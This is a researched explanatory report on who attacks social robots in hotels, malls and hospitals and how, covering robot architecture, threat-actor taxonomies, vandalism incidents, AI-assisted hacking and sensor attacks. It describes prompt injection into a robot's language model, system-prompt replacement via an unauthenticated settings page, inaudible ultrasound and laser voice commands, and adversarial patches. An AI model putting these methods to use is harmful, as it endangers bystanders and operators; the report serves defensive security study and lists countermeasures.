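# Threat actors and attack methods against networked social robots in public places

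## What is a networked social robot, and what can an attacker reach?

A social robot is a physical machine that interacts with people by speech, gesture, screen or movement and follows social norms, such as giving way in a corridor. Hotels, restaurants, hospitals, shops and museums use social robots to greet visitors, carry things and answer questions. Most of these robots depend on a network to exchange data with other devices in the building and with distant computers run by their makers or other companies, and these connections give outsiders ways to get in. Security researchers define a threat actor as any person, group or organisation that could, deliberately or not, cause harm to the robot or through it. The attack surface is all the points where someone could try to get into the robot and its services, disrupt them or extract data from them.

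*A Systematic Review on Social Robots in Public Spaces* (Oruma, Sánchez-Gordón and colleagues, 2022) adopts a stricter definition with five properties: autonomy, a body, the ability to sense and respond to surroundings, the ability to interact with people and other robots, and an understanding of social norms. A restaurant robot that carries trays and shows an animated face is a borderline case, since it converses little but moves among people and yields to them. A warehouse robot that never meets a customer is not a social robot.

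A public place is an indoor or outdoor space open to people in general, whoever owns it. A shopping mall counts even though a company owns it and locks it at night. Oruma and colleagues also include care homes and rehabilitation centres that admit visitors only at certain times.

### Robots now in service

Bratislava's first humanoid hotel assistant began a trial in July 2026, according to Noviny.sk's *Robot, ktorý vás privíta* (2026). Seven AlphaBot robots served drinks to journalists for a week at the media centre of the November 2026 APEC summit in Shenzhen, and People's Daily Online's *Tech innovator advances embodied intelligence with productivity-oriented robots* (2026) lists the city's airport among their other workplaces. China Daily's *Robots wow travelers over weeklong holiday* (2026) reported that robots at a theme park in South China answered children's questions about marine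 animals over the October holiday. Some robots also operate outdoors. Digital Journal's *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers* (2026) describes one walking down a packed Fifth Avenue in December.

Published sales counts don't separate out social robots in public places, so their number is hard to pin down. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, reported almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025, up 24%, in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Nearly half of them move goods, often in areas the public doesn't enter. Hospitality robots were the second-largest group, and most of those guide people, give information or show a remote person on a screen. The IFR's 2024 figure for that group was a little over 42,000, according to Industrial Meeting's *Professional service robot sales reached 200000 units in 2024*.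 These totals come from a sample of suppliers (238 for 2025), and the IFR strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's.

Humanoids are fewer, and trackers disagree on how many have shipped. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put shipments in the first half of 2026 at over 22,000, while TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gave about 19,100 for the same period. Counterpoint estimated that roughly 19% went into service and guidance, or about 4,000 machines. That share may be rising. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) relays Counterpoint's third-quarter count of more than 16,000, with most of the growth coming from robots that serve people in parks, shops and other public places. Still, a visitor is much more likely to meet a wheeled delivery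 or guide robot than a humanoid. The Chinese maker KEENON (2026) says it alone has deployed more than 100,000 service robots in over 70 countries and regions, with customers such as Hilton and Burger King.

### The parts of the robot and its services

A robot's cameras, microphones, touch sensors and distance sensors collect data about its surroundings. Attackers can target these sensors by spoofing, which means passing off a false signal, identity or message as real. One or more on-board computers, often running Linux, process the sensor data. Programs on these computers exchange messages through software called middleware, commonly ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System. For example, one program might publish a nearby person's position on a named channel, and another might read that channel and set the speed of the wheels. The motors, speaker and screen then produce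 what the visitor sees and hears.

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, divide the same machinery in humanoid robots into seven layers: physical parts, sensing, data processing, middleware, decision-making, application and social interface. After reading 89 studies, they concluded that security problems cluster where one layer passes data to the next.

Much of a social robot's apparent intelligence runs on computers elsewhere, because speech and language models need a lot of computing power and the robot's body and battery are small. Well-known social robots such as NAO, Pepper and Furhat have no on-board graphics processor, the chip that usually runs such models, and fewer than 20 of the 263 robots in one large database specify one, according to *EmojiVoice* (2025). Newer robots do have one. Many robots without one send the work to the cloud, meaning computers that a company runs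 in a data centre and rents out over the internet.

To get there, the data crosses local wireless links, usually Wi-Fi, with Bluetooth for short distances. Someone within reach of the same local network or short-range radio link is network-adjacent to the robot. Staff often use the same links to set up the robot through a companion app on a phone or in a browser. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes one such arrangement. The robot, the Reachy Mini Lite, is a small desktop machine with a camera, microphones, speaker and moving head. An ordinary PC runs its conversation program and a settings page, and a cloud platform runs the language model. The settings include a "personality", which consists mainly of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before any conversation.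 When someone applies a new personality, the program reconnects to the cloud and sends the new instructions.

A fleet management service is the server, on site or in the maker's cloud, that monitors and commands many robots; KEENON mentions single venues with more than 20 robots. An update server delivers new software, which requires broad access to the robot. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019), a draft by robotics engineers, lists the update server as an entry point because it can read and write the files on the robot's computers. Anyone who controls it could install a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, or a hidden trigger in a trained model, left on purpose or by neglect.

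People also reach the robot through these services. The IFR notes that humanoids often still require teleoperation, in which a person elsewhere steers the machine. Moulard and colleagues count teleoperators and cloud developers among those who can affect a robot from a distance.

### One question, from microphone to movement

Suppose a hotel guest asks a lobby robot to show the way to the breakfast room. Products differ, and the sequence below combines several published designs. In engineering, one component trusts another when it acts on the other's data without checking it independently.

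1. Software on the robot checks the microphone signal for a wake phrase. *Casting Everything to Online API Services* (2026), a survey of speech recognition in robots, describes this division of labour: the robot detects the phrase and perhaps a few simple commands, and the cloud handles the rest. The software trusts that a matching sound came from a person who wants service. Everyone else in the lobby trusts the software to keep their conversations out of the cloud.
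2. The robot sends the recorded question over the hotel's Wi-Fi to a transcription service. It trusts that the network has led it to the genuine service and that the returned text matches the guest's words. The service, for its part, trusts that the recording came from a paying customer's robot.
3. Another program joins the transcript to the system prompt and passes both to a language model. In *SRWToolkit* (2025), a toolkit for building social robots, the administrator writes that prompt. The model has no independent way to find out who wrote it. Nor can the model reliably separate a question from an order hidden inside one, which makes prompt injection possible: placing instructions in what a language model hears, sees or reads so that it treats them as its own task.
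4. A speech service turns the model's answer into audio and the robot plays it. The speaker plays any audio that arrives through the right channel, and the guest takes the voice to be the hotel's.
5. The model's reply also contains a command to move. *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* (2025) describes a script that looks for a reply in a fixed format and publishes it as a motion command on a ROS 2 channel. The script trusts the model, and the motor controller trusts the channel.
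6. If breakfast is on another floor, the robot asks the building's control system for a lift. The lift trusts the robot or the maker's cloud, and the fleet management service trusts the position that the robot reports.

Designers can put checks between these steps. *VoiceGuard* (2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted assistive arm, not a social robot, in which a separate program inspects every request and can refuse it before the arm moves. The spoken stop command works without a network. *RoboGesture* (2026) makes a Unitree G1 humanoid gesture as it talks, and a safety filter corrects each movement before the motors carry it out. That filter checks whether the movement is stable and avoids the robot's own body, but not whether the person behind the command was authorized to give it, so it would allow a stable walk to the wrong room.

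Moulard and colleagues use a hypothetical robot to show how much harm misplaced trust in one component could cause. The robot follows a person and speeds up as the person gets further away, relying on a third-party program to estimate the distance. If that program falsely reports that the person is far away, the robot accelerates into someone standing right in front of it, even though the motors, wheels and middleware all work as designed. They recommend treating third-party components as untrusted by confining them, checking their messages and giving them no more access than they need.

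### Who may give orders, and how far a break-in goes

Four terms recur in accounts of attacks, and the lobby robot illustrates them all. When the receptionist sends the robot upstairs from a tablet, authentication checks whether the request comes from the receptionist's account or, say, a guest's phone. Authorisation checks whether that person may do what the request asks, for example command this robot and not one in another hotel that uses the same cloud service. Authorisation is easy to forget because logins work normally without it. Authentication can also be missing. Akingbola and colleagues demonstrated this on their own Reachy Mini Lite on a private network, where any device that could reach the settings page could replace the system prompt.

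Root access here means full administrative control of a computer inside the robot. It gives an attacker much more control than the ability to send a false command, such as one that sends the robot to the wrong floor. An attacker with root access can read the microphone directly, before the wake-phrase software has discarded anything, so the assurance that nearby conversations stay on the robot no longer holds. They can also switch off other software checks or make their changes survive a restart.

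In remote code execution, an attacker runs their own program on a device without touching it. This often leads to root access, but the program may start with few privileges, and the attacker may then need a second flaw to gain the rest. Moulard and colleagues give the example of a flaw in a short-range radio protocol that lets someone nearby run code on the robot, and recommend disabling unused protocols and updating the software behind the others. When researchers publish a flaw of this kind, it may receive a CVE, which is a public catalogue number, and a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10 by a standard formula.

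### What 40 delivery robots have in common

The best count of how many robots in service have all these parts covers indoor delivery robots, which carry meals, linen or medicines through hotels, restaurants and hospitals. In *Poster: On the Cyber-Physical Security of Commercial Indoor Delivery Robot Systems* (2024), Alshammari, Luo and Chen of the University of California, Irvine, took 14 leading companies from market reports, searched the companies' websites for models on sale between April and June 2023, and found 40. They recorded each model's features from public material: datasheets for 21 models, user manuals for 15 and videos for 24, with some overlap.

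| Feature | Share of the 40 models | What it connects or exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency button | 100% | Anyone within reach can stop the robot |
| Touchscreen | 55% | Anyone within reach can enter commands |
| Lift control | 37.5% | The building's own machinery |
| Maker's cloud | 30% | Computers outside the building |
| Link to the hotel's systems | 25% | Other hotel software |
| Mobile app | 22.5% | Staff phones |

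The percentages show how many models have a given feature according to public documents, and these features are not necessarily flaws. A robot is not insecure just because it can call a lift, and an emergency button protects people even though a prankster can press it. The network figures are probably too low. Only 5% of the models had a recorded local network connection and 5% a fleet management tool, yet 25% could work with other robots, which is hard without some link between them. Manufacturers have no particular reason to mention the cloud in a datasheet, so the 30% figure is better read as a minimum.

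The team also obtained the Android app that runs on one of the models. The app had no protection against tampering, and the researchers altered its screens. Its backup setting would also let someone copy stored data, which could include indoor maps, delivery schedules and customer details. An attacker would first need the software. The team considered this realistic because anyone can buy or rent the same model. The usual fixes are to have the app detect changes to its own code and to keep private data out of backups. The researchers tested only the software, not robots in hotels or hospitals.

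### What a public place changes

Surve and colleagues call humanoids "perimeter-less assets" because they work outside secured facilities, where anyone can walk up to them. A stranger can touch a robot's screen, cover a camera, look for an open port or talk to it. Oruma and colleagues add that staff supervise such robots little or not at all, and that the robots move slowly or stand still. This gives an attacker time to study a robot and return the next day.

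The network may be shared as well. On many home and small-business Wi-Fi networks, every device with the password can contact every other, so a visitor's laptop could reach the robot's settings page. But Akingbola and colleagues point out that many access points, and most business and guest networks, can block traffic between wireless devices, which would prevent this. Whether a guest in a hotel lobby can reach the robot may therefore depend on a setting that the robot's maker does not control and the hotel manager may not know about.

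Unlike the owner of a home robot, bystanders such as a person crossing a lobby or a child who stops to wave have neither bought the robot nor seen its terms of use. A wake phrase limits which sounds leave the robot, but it does not restrict a camera that stays on because the robot needs it to steer. In 2022, Oruma and colleagues found no standard that set privacy requirements for social robots in public places.

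The people around the robot are both possible attackers and possible victims. Oruma and colleagues divide threats by direction, following the robot security researcher Víctor Mayoral-Vilches. Threats from the public to the robot include theft, vandalism, false sensor signals and intrusion through the network. Threats from the robot to the public include injury, damaged property, secret recording and behaviour that frightens or offends. The second kind can occur without an attacker, since a malfunction can also drive a robot into someone's legs.

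In a deliberate attack, someone may well take over the robot first and then use it against the people nearby. Alshammari and colleagues list attacker goals that fit this pattern, including sending a delivery to the wrong place, swapping its contents for something harmful, crashing the robot into people, and stealing maps of the building and information about those inside. Much of the harm falls on guests, patients and passers-by, so an operator who worries only about losing an expensive machine will miss most of these goals.

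## Who would attack a robot in a public place, and why?

Most people seen attacking robots in public places are children or annoyed adults. They push, kick or block the robot, which takes no technical skill. Security researchers have also hacked robots, usually in a laboratory and to get flaws fixed. Academic lists of threat actors also include thieves, blackmailers, business rivals and foreign governments, but mostly as hypothetical attackers.

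### The academic lists

The fullest list comes from Oruma and colleagues. In August 2022 they searched five academic databases for work published between 2010 and 2021, and found 1,469 papers. They discarded 1,080 as irrelevant and others as duplicates, reviews or front matter. They read the remaining 74 in full and kept 13, then found eight more through the references and citations of those papers. They describe the result as 21 papers out of 1,469, although only 13 of the 21 came from the search. Their supplementary materials give the reason for excluding each paper.

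The team sorted threat actors by access, intent and resources, using a scheme from earlier work on cyber-attacks. Insiders include employees and vendors, and everyone else is an outsider. Some actors mean harm, while others cause it through carelessness or poor training. Their resources range from those of one person to those of a country. For example, a receptionist who sticks the robot's password to the front desk is an insider with few resources who causes harm unintentionally, while a foreign intelligence service is an outsider with many resources that intends harm.

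An appendix to the review lists 29 kinds of actor, among them spies, academic research groups and "wannabes". Several overlap, and it is hard to see how a "malicious user" differs from a "malevolent user". Oruma and colleagues also propose a simpler grouping: people inside the organisation, people outside it, people in the supply chain and people physically near the robot. They added the supply chain partly because the 21 studies omitted some of the companies that build robots or provide their cloud and AI services. They also count fires, floods and wars as actors, which is too broad a definition to be useful here.

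The review lists seven motives: gathering information, gaining higher access privileges, changing data, reading or stealing data, running unauthorised commands, disrupting the service, and damaging property. "Technical aims" would be a more natural term, since attackers gain higher privileges in order to do something else with them.

Oruma and colleagues list the underlying reasons separately as outcomes, such as financial gain, blackmail, business advantage and embarrassment. They concede that outcome and motive are sometimes hard to tell apart.

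They also counted how many of the 21 studies dealt with each kind of threat. Some studies fall under several headings.

| Kind of threat | Studies | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 14 (67%) | Attacks on software, hardware, networks and cloud services, and trickery aimed at people |
| Social | 10 (48%) | Mainly robots that break social norms, for example by coming too close |
| Physical | 6 (29%) | Injury to people, and abuse, vandalism or theft of the robot |
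| Public space | 4 (19%) | Damage to property, and events such as fire, flood and war |

These shares measure what researchers chose to study, so they don't show how often robots suffer each kind of attack. Much of the "social" category involves no attacker. Eighteen of the studies examined threats from robots to people and their surroundings, and only six examined threats to robots from people and their surroundings.

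Researchers have watched children attack robots, but many of the other actors are only named in papers. Mentions of competitors, cyber criminals and disgruntled staff all trace back to the same 2019 study of a platform for detecting attacks on robots. Oruma and colleagues report Víctor Mayoral-Vilches's conclusion, from an earlier review of robot security, that most practitioners in social robotics had yet to see a cyber-attack.

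*Threat Actors and Methods of Attack to Social Robots in Public Spaces* (Ayele, Chockalingam and Lau, 2023) covers the same subject in 12 pages, pairing the actors with their methods. It is not an independent check on the review, because Ayele and Chockalingam work at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, as does one of the review's authors. Ayele also worked with Oruma on *Security Aspects of Social Robots in Public Spaces*, a survey of the wider research field. Any agreement among these works may just reflect a shared starting point.

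### Children

The best field evidence comes from Japan, where Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015) studied how a robot might get away from children who mistreat it, in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, they sent a remotely operated Robovie 2 on patrol through a shopping complex in Osaka. When someone stood in its way, the robot politely asked them to step aside. If they didn't, it went in the opposite direction. Some children blocked it on purpose, particularly when they were in groups without an adult.

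*Why Do Children Abuse Robots?* (2015), a short paper, describes children in a mall hallway who insulted a social robot, repeatedly blocked its path and sometimes went further, kicking and punching it. The abuse was real, although the robot was there for research.

The children needed only to reach the robot. They took advantage of the way it gives way to people, a defining feature of a social robot that also makes it easy to trap. Oruma and colleagues found that children abuse robots this way out of curiosity, for fun and in imitation of other children, so a child who kicks a robot may simply want to see how it reacts.

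Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023) followed children from first encountering a robot to seriously abusing it and then leaving, and built a model of the process. If kicking usually comes at the end of a sequence, staff have a chance to step in before it starts. One of the studies in Oruma and colleagues' review recommends this early intervention, along with keeping other children from copying the first child. Brščić and colleagues had the robot plan its route to avoid abuse, which helps where no staff are watching.

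### Vandals and protesters

Adults also attack robots. IEEE Spectrum recalled hitchBOT, a talking robot that hitchhiked until vandals, apparently adults, wrecked it. More recently, people have attacked the small wheeled robots that deliver takeaway meals along American pavements. These are borderline social robots, like restaurant robots that carry trays, and some have light-up eyes.

The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes several attacks within about a year. A crowd in Los Angeles surrounded a delivery robot and pounded it. A man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves toppling a robot and slamming it onto the pavement, and the video drew nearly 2.5 million views. The article gives no rate of attacks per robot or per delivery, so it doesn't show whether vandalism is routine or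 is rare and gets attention because it makes good video.

An attacker can disable some robots without touching their software. If a robot cannot right itself, knocking it over puts it out of service until someone helps. In Los Angeles, a passer-by named Jag Gonzalez found such a robot lying face down and set it back on its wheels. Three hours later, Gonzalez saw an unsteady pedestrian kicking the same robot on another corner.

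The clearest case of someone acting against a robot over job losses is a protest. On 14 October 2026, Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, stood in front of a robot carrying an Uber Eats order in Philadelphia and refused to move. Police arrested her for disorderly conduct. According to Daily Tribune's *Rogue bot* (2026), Marvin took up the cause of delivery workers whom robots are replacing, and is contesting the charge on free-speech grounds. Sottile's *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (2026) reports that she had made a habit of blocking the robots and says she will do it again.

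This is weak evidence that job loss is a general motive. Marvin is retired and was defending other people's work. The Sacramento video was captioned "Protecting the world from AI", which could refer to jobs or a broader fear of AI, or may only have been meant to attract viewers. Drink and boredom would also explain many kicks. Job loss is also not among the seven motives in Oruma and colleagues' review, although their "disgruntled staff" could include people with this grievance.

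The motive would matter more if staff shared it. A hotel porter whose work a robot is taking over could sabotage it discreetly by leaving it uncharged, blocking its route with a luggage trolley or giving its password to someone else. This remains hypothetical, but an employer can reduce the risk by telling staff how the robot will affect their jobs and by limiting what each account can do.

### Pranksters, harassers and stalkers

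A prankster wants a laugh or an audience, and can start with the touchscreen, microphone or emergency button that the robot offers the public. Oruma and colleagues describe a more technical type, "wannabes", who want recognition for a newly acquired skill. The Sacramento men show that people will damage a robot for a video. Evidence of pranksters hacking social robots is harder to find, though trying a default password is not a big step from pressing buttons.

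A more serious case occurred in Cologne on 10 October 2026. A 16-year-old girl told police that a robot about four feet tall had grabbed her buttocks and made thrusting motions against her outside a fast-food outlet. Daily Tribune, relaying a BBC report, writes that police seized the robot and arrested a boy of 16 and a man of 19 whom they suspected of operating it. Officers also took the suspects' phones to find out whether they had used them to control the robot. The report doesn't establish what the robot was built to do, and nothing in it suggests that anyone hacked the machine. If the allegation is true, the people who used the robot to assault the girl were already authorised to control it, so better passwords would not have stopped them.

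Stalkers and voyeurs want access to the robot's cameras and microphones, or to records that reveal where a particular person is. At the 2024 DEF CON security conference, Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke showed that attackers could hijack Ecovacs home robots over Bluetooth and switch on their cameras and microphones. Other researchers found that the unencrypted parts of a robot vacuum's network traffic alone revealed when its user was active. Both demonstrations involved household robots, not social robots in public places.

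A voyeur would probably gain less from a robot in a hotel lobby than from one in a bedroom. A stalker might gain more from a robot in a public place, since a delivery robot's schedule can link a guest's name to a room number, and a hospital robot may pass the same patient every day. Makers can limit the damage by requiring authentication on short-range radio links and fitting a camera light that software cannot switch off. Operators can delete delivery records once they no longer need them.

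### Thieves, extortionists, competitors and insiders

A thief may want the robot, its cargo or its data. Taking the cargo requires only a moment alone with the robot and a way to open the compartment. Stealing the whole robot takes more effort, and its cameras and location sensors make it awkward to keep. Oruma and colleagues found theft in two of their studies, but one was a focus group and the other an experiment on how robots can manipulate people, so neither documents a real theft of a robot. A lock that opens only for the intended recipient would deter opportunists, and encrypted storage would protect the data if someone took the robot.

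An extortionist makes money by threatening to keep a robot out of service or to release what it has recorded. The obvious tool is ransomware, which blocks the use of a machine or its data until the owner pays. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) cites Akerbeltz, ransomware that several of the same researchers created in 2020 to demonstrate such an attack on industrial arms from Universal Robots. These arms are not social robots and don't work in public places. A restaurant could refuse to pay more easily than a hospital that relied on a fleet of robots to move medicines, because it could fall back on waiters. Clean backups and a way to work without the robots would reduce the pressure to pay in either case.

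Competitors could gain from stealing a rival's trade secrets or embarrassing it in public. They have the money to hire skilled people, and they can buy the same robot and take it apart at leisure. They also have a lot to lose if they get caught. Oruma and colleagues' review cites only the 2019 study mentioned above as evidence for this threat, so it is one of the most weakly supported entries on the list.

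Insiders can do the most damage with the least skill, because they already hold keys, passwords or the tablet that commands the robot. Oruma and colleagues count cleaners, maintenance crews, sales agents and delivery staff as insiders, along with employees. They also consider an authorised user whom criminals force to cooperate by kidnapping a relative. Their review covers one study of how to protect a social robot's data from an insider with root access. The study tested a proposal to isolate sensitive data in a protected part of the processor, but did not document an actual insider attack. Simpler precautions are to close accounts on the day people leave and to give cleaners' accounts only the access their work requires.

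### Political groups and states

Two of the 21 studies mention terrorists, who might use a robot to injure people or destroy property for an ideological cause. A less violent group might prefer to make a robot in a busy station repeat a slogan. Either group would need to control the robot, and would choose to use one only if it had some advantage over a placard or a cheaper weapon. Marvin's protest was political, but she acted openly and did not try to take control of the robot.

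States have the skill and patience to break into robots through suppliers or cloud services, and they might value a moving camera inside an airport or hospital. Oruma and colleagues cite two studies that name states as potential attackers and suggest their goals would be economic damage and political use of stolen information. Neither study documents a state attack on a social robot, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened, because competent spies try not to be noticed.

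Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues may have come across snooping while examining a robot lawnmower. An outside client had stayed connected to the maker's message server for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. The team did not establish who ran the client, which could have been an intruder, a contractor or another researcher. The lawnmower was not a social robot, and the episode mainly shows that data can leave a fleet for weeks without anyone outside the company knowing why.

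### Researchers and makers

Security researchers are the best-documented technical attackers. They seek publications, reputation or business, and usually want the maker to fix what they find. They typically buy the robot, which gives them unlimited time and physical access that a stranger in a lobby lacks. In one study in Oruma and colleagues' review, researchers tested the humanoid robot Pepper in a laboratory rather than in a public place, and managed to change its root password and run their own code.

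Criminals can read published papers about vulnerabilities too, so researchers usually warn the maker first and withhold details until it has a fix. This works only if the maker is willing to listen. Hypershell, which makes a powered exoskeleton, told Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues that it was not accepting vulnerability reports.

The robot's maker can also be a threat actor. It already has access because it writes the software and often runs the cloud service. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that two of three consumer robots failed to comply with European data-protection law. Problems included sending data without documented consent. The findings show excessive data collection, but not intent to harm. Before putting a robot in a lobby, a buyer can ask the maker for a list of the data it sends and test it on an isolated network.

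### AI assistance lowers the skill needed

Hacking a robot used to require knowledge of several fields, such as radio protocols, robotic middleware and cloud services. An AI agent can now supply much of that knowledge. It identifies the services a device exposes, suggests a possible weakness, tests it, reads the result and tries something else. It can also combine two small flaws into a serious one, which previously took experience.

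Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested this with CAI, an open-source security agent, on a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot, none of which is a social robot. They gave CAI only each product's name. It then looked for network connections and weaknesses while human operators guided it and stepped in when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud. Where feasible, the team confirmed the flaws by exploiting them.

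They reported 38 flaws: nine in the lawnmower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. They rated 30 of these as high or critical severity using CVSS. The work took about seven hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. All three products had basic authentication flaws that proper login checks and a different password for every device would have prevented.

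The experiment does not show that anyone can now do this, as the paper claims, because it did not test beginners. The operators were professionals, many of them from Alias Robotics, the company that develops CAI and a security product for robots. The times were approximate and the comparison was not controlled. An outside human team also examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours, so the speed may be partly because the targets were easy. The 33 hours amount to about a working week, much less than the "months" of specialist work that the abstract mentions.

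Still, a fivefold saving is large, and AI agents have improved since the study appeared in March 2026. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also cite work in which language models reproduced attacks on published flaws for an average of $2.77 each. At that price, a robot that misses an update becomes a target for people who could not have found the flaw themselves.

AI most helps attackers who have a motive and some access but lack the skill, such as a dismissed employee who remembers the Wi-Fi password, a stalker staying at the hotel, or a small-time extortionist. Professionals and states can work faster and attack more robot models at once. AI doesn't help a child or a man with a grudge who simply kicks the robot. Limiting access is still worthwhile because AI does not by itself put an attacker within Bluetooth range or onto an isolated network. Makers can use the same tools to find flaws before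 they sell the robot.

### The actors compared

In the table, "observed" means that a real incident was reported, and "demonstrated" means that researchers carried out the attack themselves. "Hypothetical" means that the studies discussed above describe such an attacker but do not document an attack, though one may have happened.

| Actor | Goal | Access and skill | Likely method | Best evidence |
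|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Curiosity, fun | Within reach; no skill | Blocking, hitting | Observed: social robot in a mall |
| Vandals | Anger, attention | Within reach; no skill | Kicking, toppling | Observed: delivery robots on streets |
| People worried about jobs | Protest, revenge | Within reach, or staff access; little skill | Blocking, quiet sabotage | Observed as a protest; hypothetical as sabotage |
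| Pranksters | Laughs, recognition | Screen, voice or Wi-Fi; little skill | Misusing controls, guessing passwords | Observed as filmed vandalism; hypothetical as hacking |
| Harassers | Humiliation, intimidation | Control of a robot; little skill | Steering it at someone | Observed: alleged assault in Cologne |
| Stalkers and voyeurs | Watching or finding someone | Radio link or cloud; moderate skill | Hijacking cameras, reading records | Demonstrated: home robots |
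| Thieves | Robot, cargo or data | Within reach; little skill | Carrying it off, opening compartments | Hypothetical |
| Extortionists | Money | Network or cloud; moderate to high skill | Ransomware, blackmail | Demonstrated: industrial robots |
| Competitors | Business advantage | Own copy of the robot; high skill | Espionage, sabotage | Hypothetical |
| Insiders | Money, revenge, or none if accidental | Existing accounts and keys; little skill | Misusing permissions | Hypothetical |
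| Political groups | Publicity, injury, damage | Within reach or network; skill varies | Hijacking speech or movement | Hypothetical |
| States | Intelligence, economic damage | Suppliers or cloud; high skill | Long-term surveillance | Hypothetical |
| Security researchers | Fixes, reputation, business | Own copy of the robot; high skill | Controlled break-ins | Demonstrated: Pepper in a laboratory |
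| Makers | Data, remote control | Built in | Excessive collection | Observed in consumer robots; hypothetical as deliberate harm |

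## How can an attacker deceive or tap the robot's sensors?

An attacker can feed a robot's sensor a false signal, blind or jam it, or tap it by secretly reading what it records. False signals and jamming change what the robot does, so someone may notice. Tapping doesn't change the robot's behaviour, and it mostly harms the people nearby.

A false signal deceives the robot only if the sensor turns it into data and the software then accepts that data as a spoken command, a face, an obstacle or a position. Many attacks succeed only at the first stage. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers replayed false laser reflections to the driving software Baidu Apollo, which detected no obstacle in any of these trials. Jamming is easier because the attacker only has to spoil the data.

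### Microphones

Microphones can pick up commands that people nearby cannot hear. *DolphinAttack* (2017) demonstrated this with ultrasound, which is too high-pitched for human ears. The attack works because microphone amplifiers slightly distort ultrasound. The attacker plays an ultrasonic tone whose loudness follows a recorded voice, v(t), so the signal is (1 + v(t)) × cos(ωt), where ω sets the pitch of the tone. The distortion adds a little of the signal's square, which contains v(t) on its own, at the pitch of normal speech. The speech recognition software therefore receives what looks like an ordinary spoken command.

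The researchers tried this on 16 voice-controlled products, including phones, a smart speaker and a car, mostly with laboratory equipment. In a room with about 55 decibels of background noise, the maximum distance varied from 2 to 175 centimetres, which is close enough for an attacker to simply speak to the device instead.

*Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) showed that the tiny silicon microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to a flickering laser beam as if it were sound. A laser about as strong as a pointer was enough to control many smart-home devices. With a telephoto lens, the attack worked at up to 110 metres, the longest distance the team could safely test. It also worked through closed windows. The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone's opening, which is harder to keep when a robot turns or drives away.

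Ultrasound attacks have since become more practical. In *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, Ning, He and colleagues (2025) built a battery-powered device that fits in a travel bag and uses a 3D-printed part to concentrate the sound. Across ten phones and two smart speakers, it succeeded 76% of the time on average at 8.85 metres. Few of the 42 volunteers who listened for it heard anything, and those who did were within half a metre. The ultrasound does not pass well through walls or windows.

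None of these experiments used a robot. A lobby robot would be an easier target in one respect, because it has to respond to strangers, whereas Ning and colleagues assumed that the attacker could imitate the phone owner's voice. But the robot's openness to strangers also makes the attack less useful, since anyone can walk up and ask. Inaudible commands matter most if the robot also takes spoken orders that only staff are meant to give, or if the attacker wants to stay out of sight. Instructions aimed at the robot's language model can also be sent inaudibly, but they exploit a different flaw.

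One countermeasure compares the signals from the robot's microphones. Ultrasound fades faster than audible sound, so it leaves a different pattern across several microphones. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), a survey, reports that EarArray, a 2021 method, used this difference to detect inaudible commands with 99% accuracy. A similar check should help against lasers, because a narrow beam hits one microphone while a voice reaches them all. But such methods don't always work when moved from one microphone model to another. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *MetaGuardian*, therefore put a small passive cover over the microphone. In controlled tests on nine devices, it blocked every ultrasonic attack they tried within its known range, and it also stopped laser light. For important commands, a robot could also require confirmation from a staff account.

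An attacker who only wants to jam the microphones can play loud noise. The robot then has to fall back on its touchscreen.

### Cameras

A camera's software usually uses a neural network that has learned which pixel patterns tend to mean "person" or "cup". An attacker can use a computer to search for a printed pattern that makes the network more likely to give the wrong answer. The flaw is in how the network interprets the picture, even though the camera works as designed.

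Clothing printed this way can hide the wearer from software that detects people. In *AdvTiles* (2026), it worked more than 90% of the time from most viewing angles in indoor and outdoor tests. Adding a thermal camera may not help. The clothing in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) fooled software that combines colour and heat images, at distances of 2 to 15 metres. Both experiments tested detection software, not robots. A social robot that missed a person might fail to greet them or pass too close, but its rangefinder would still detect a solid object, so it would not necessarily run into them.

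Two other experiments did use real robots, though ones built to handle objects, not social robots. They ran vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026), a printed patch cut a tabletop robot's success rate from 72% to 23%, over 100 trials per condition. Retraining the model to resist such patches raised the rate to 65%. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports larger drops, from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. That attack needs some access to the model's internal signals, which a passer-by wouldn't normally have. A drinks-serving robot with the same weakness would probably fumble or spill the drinks.

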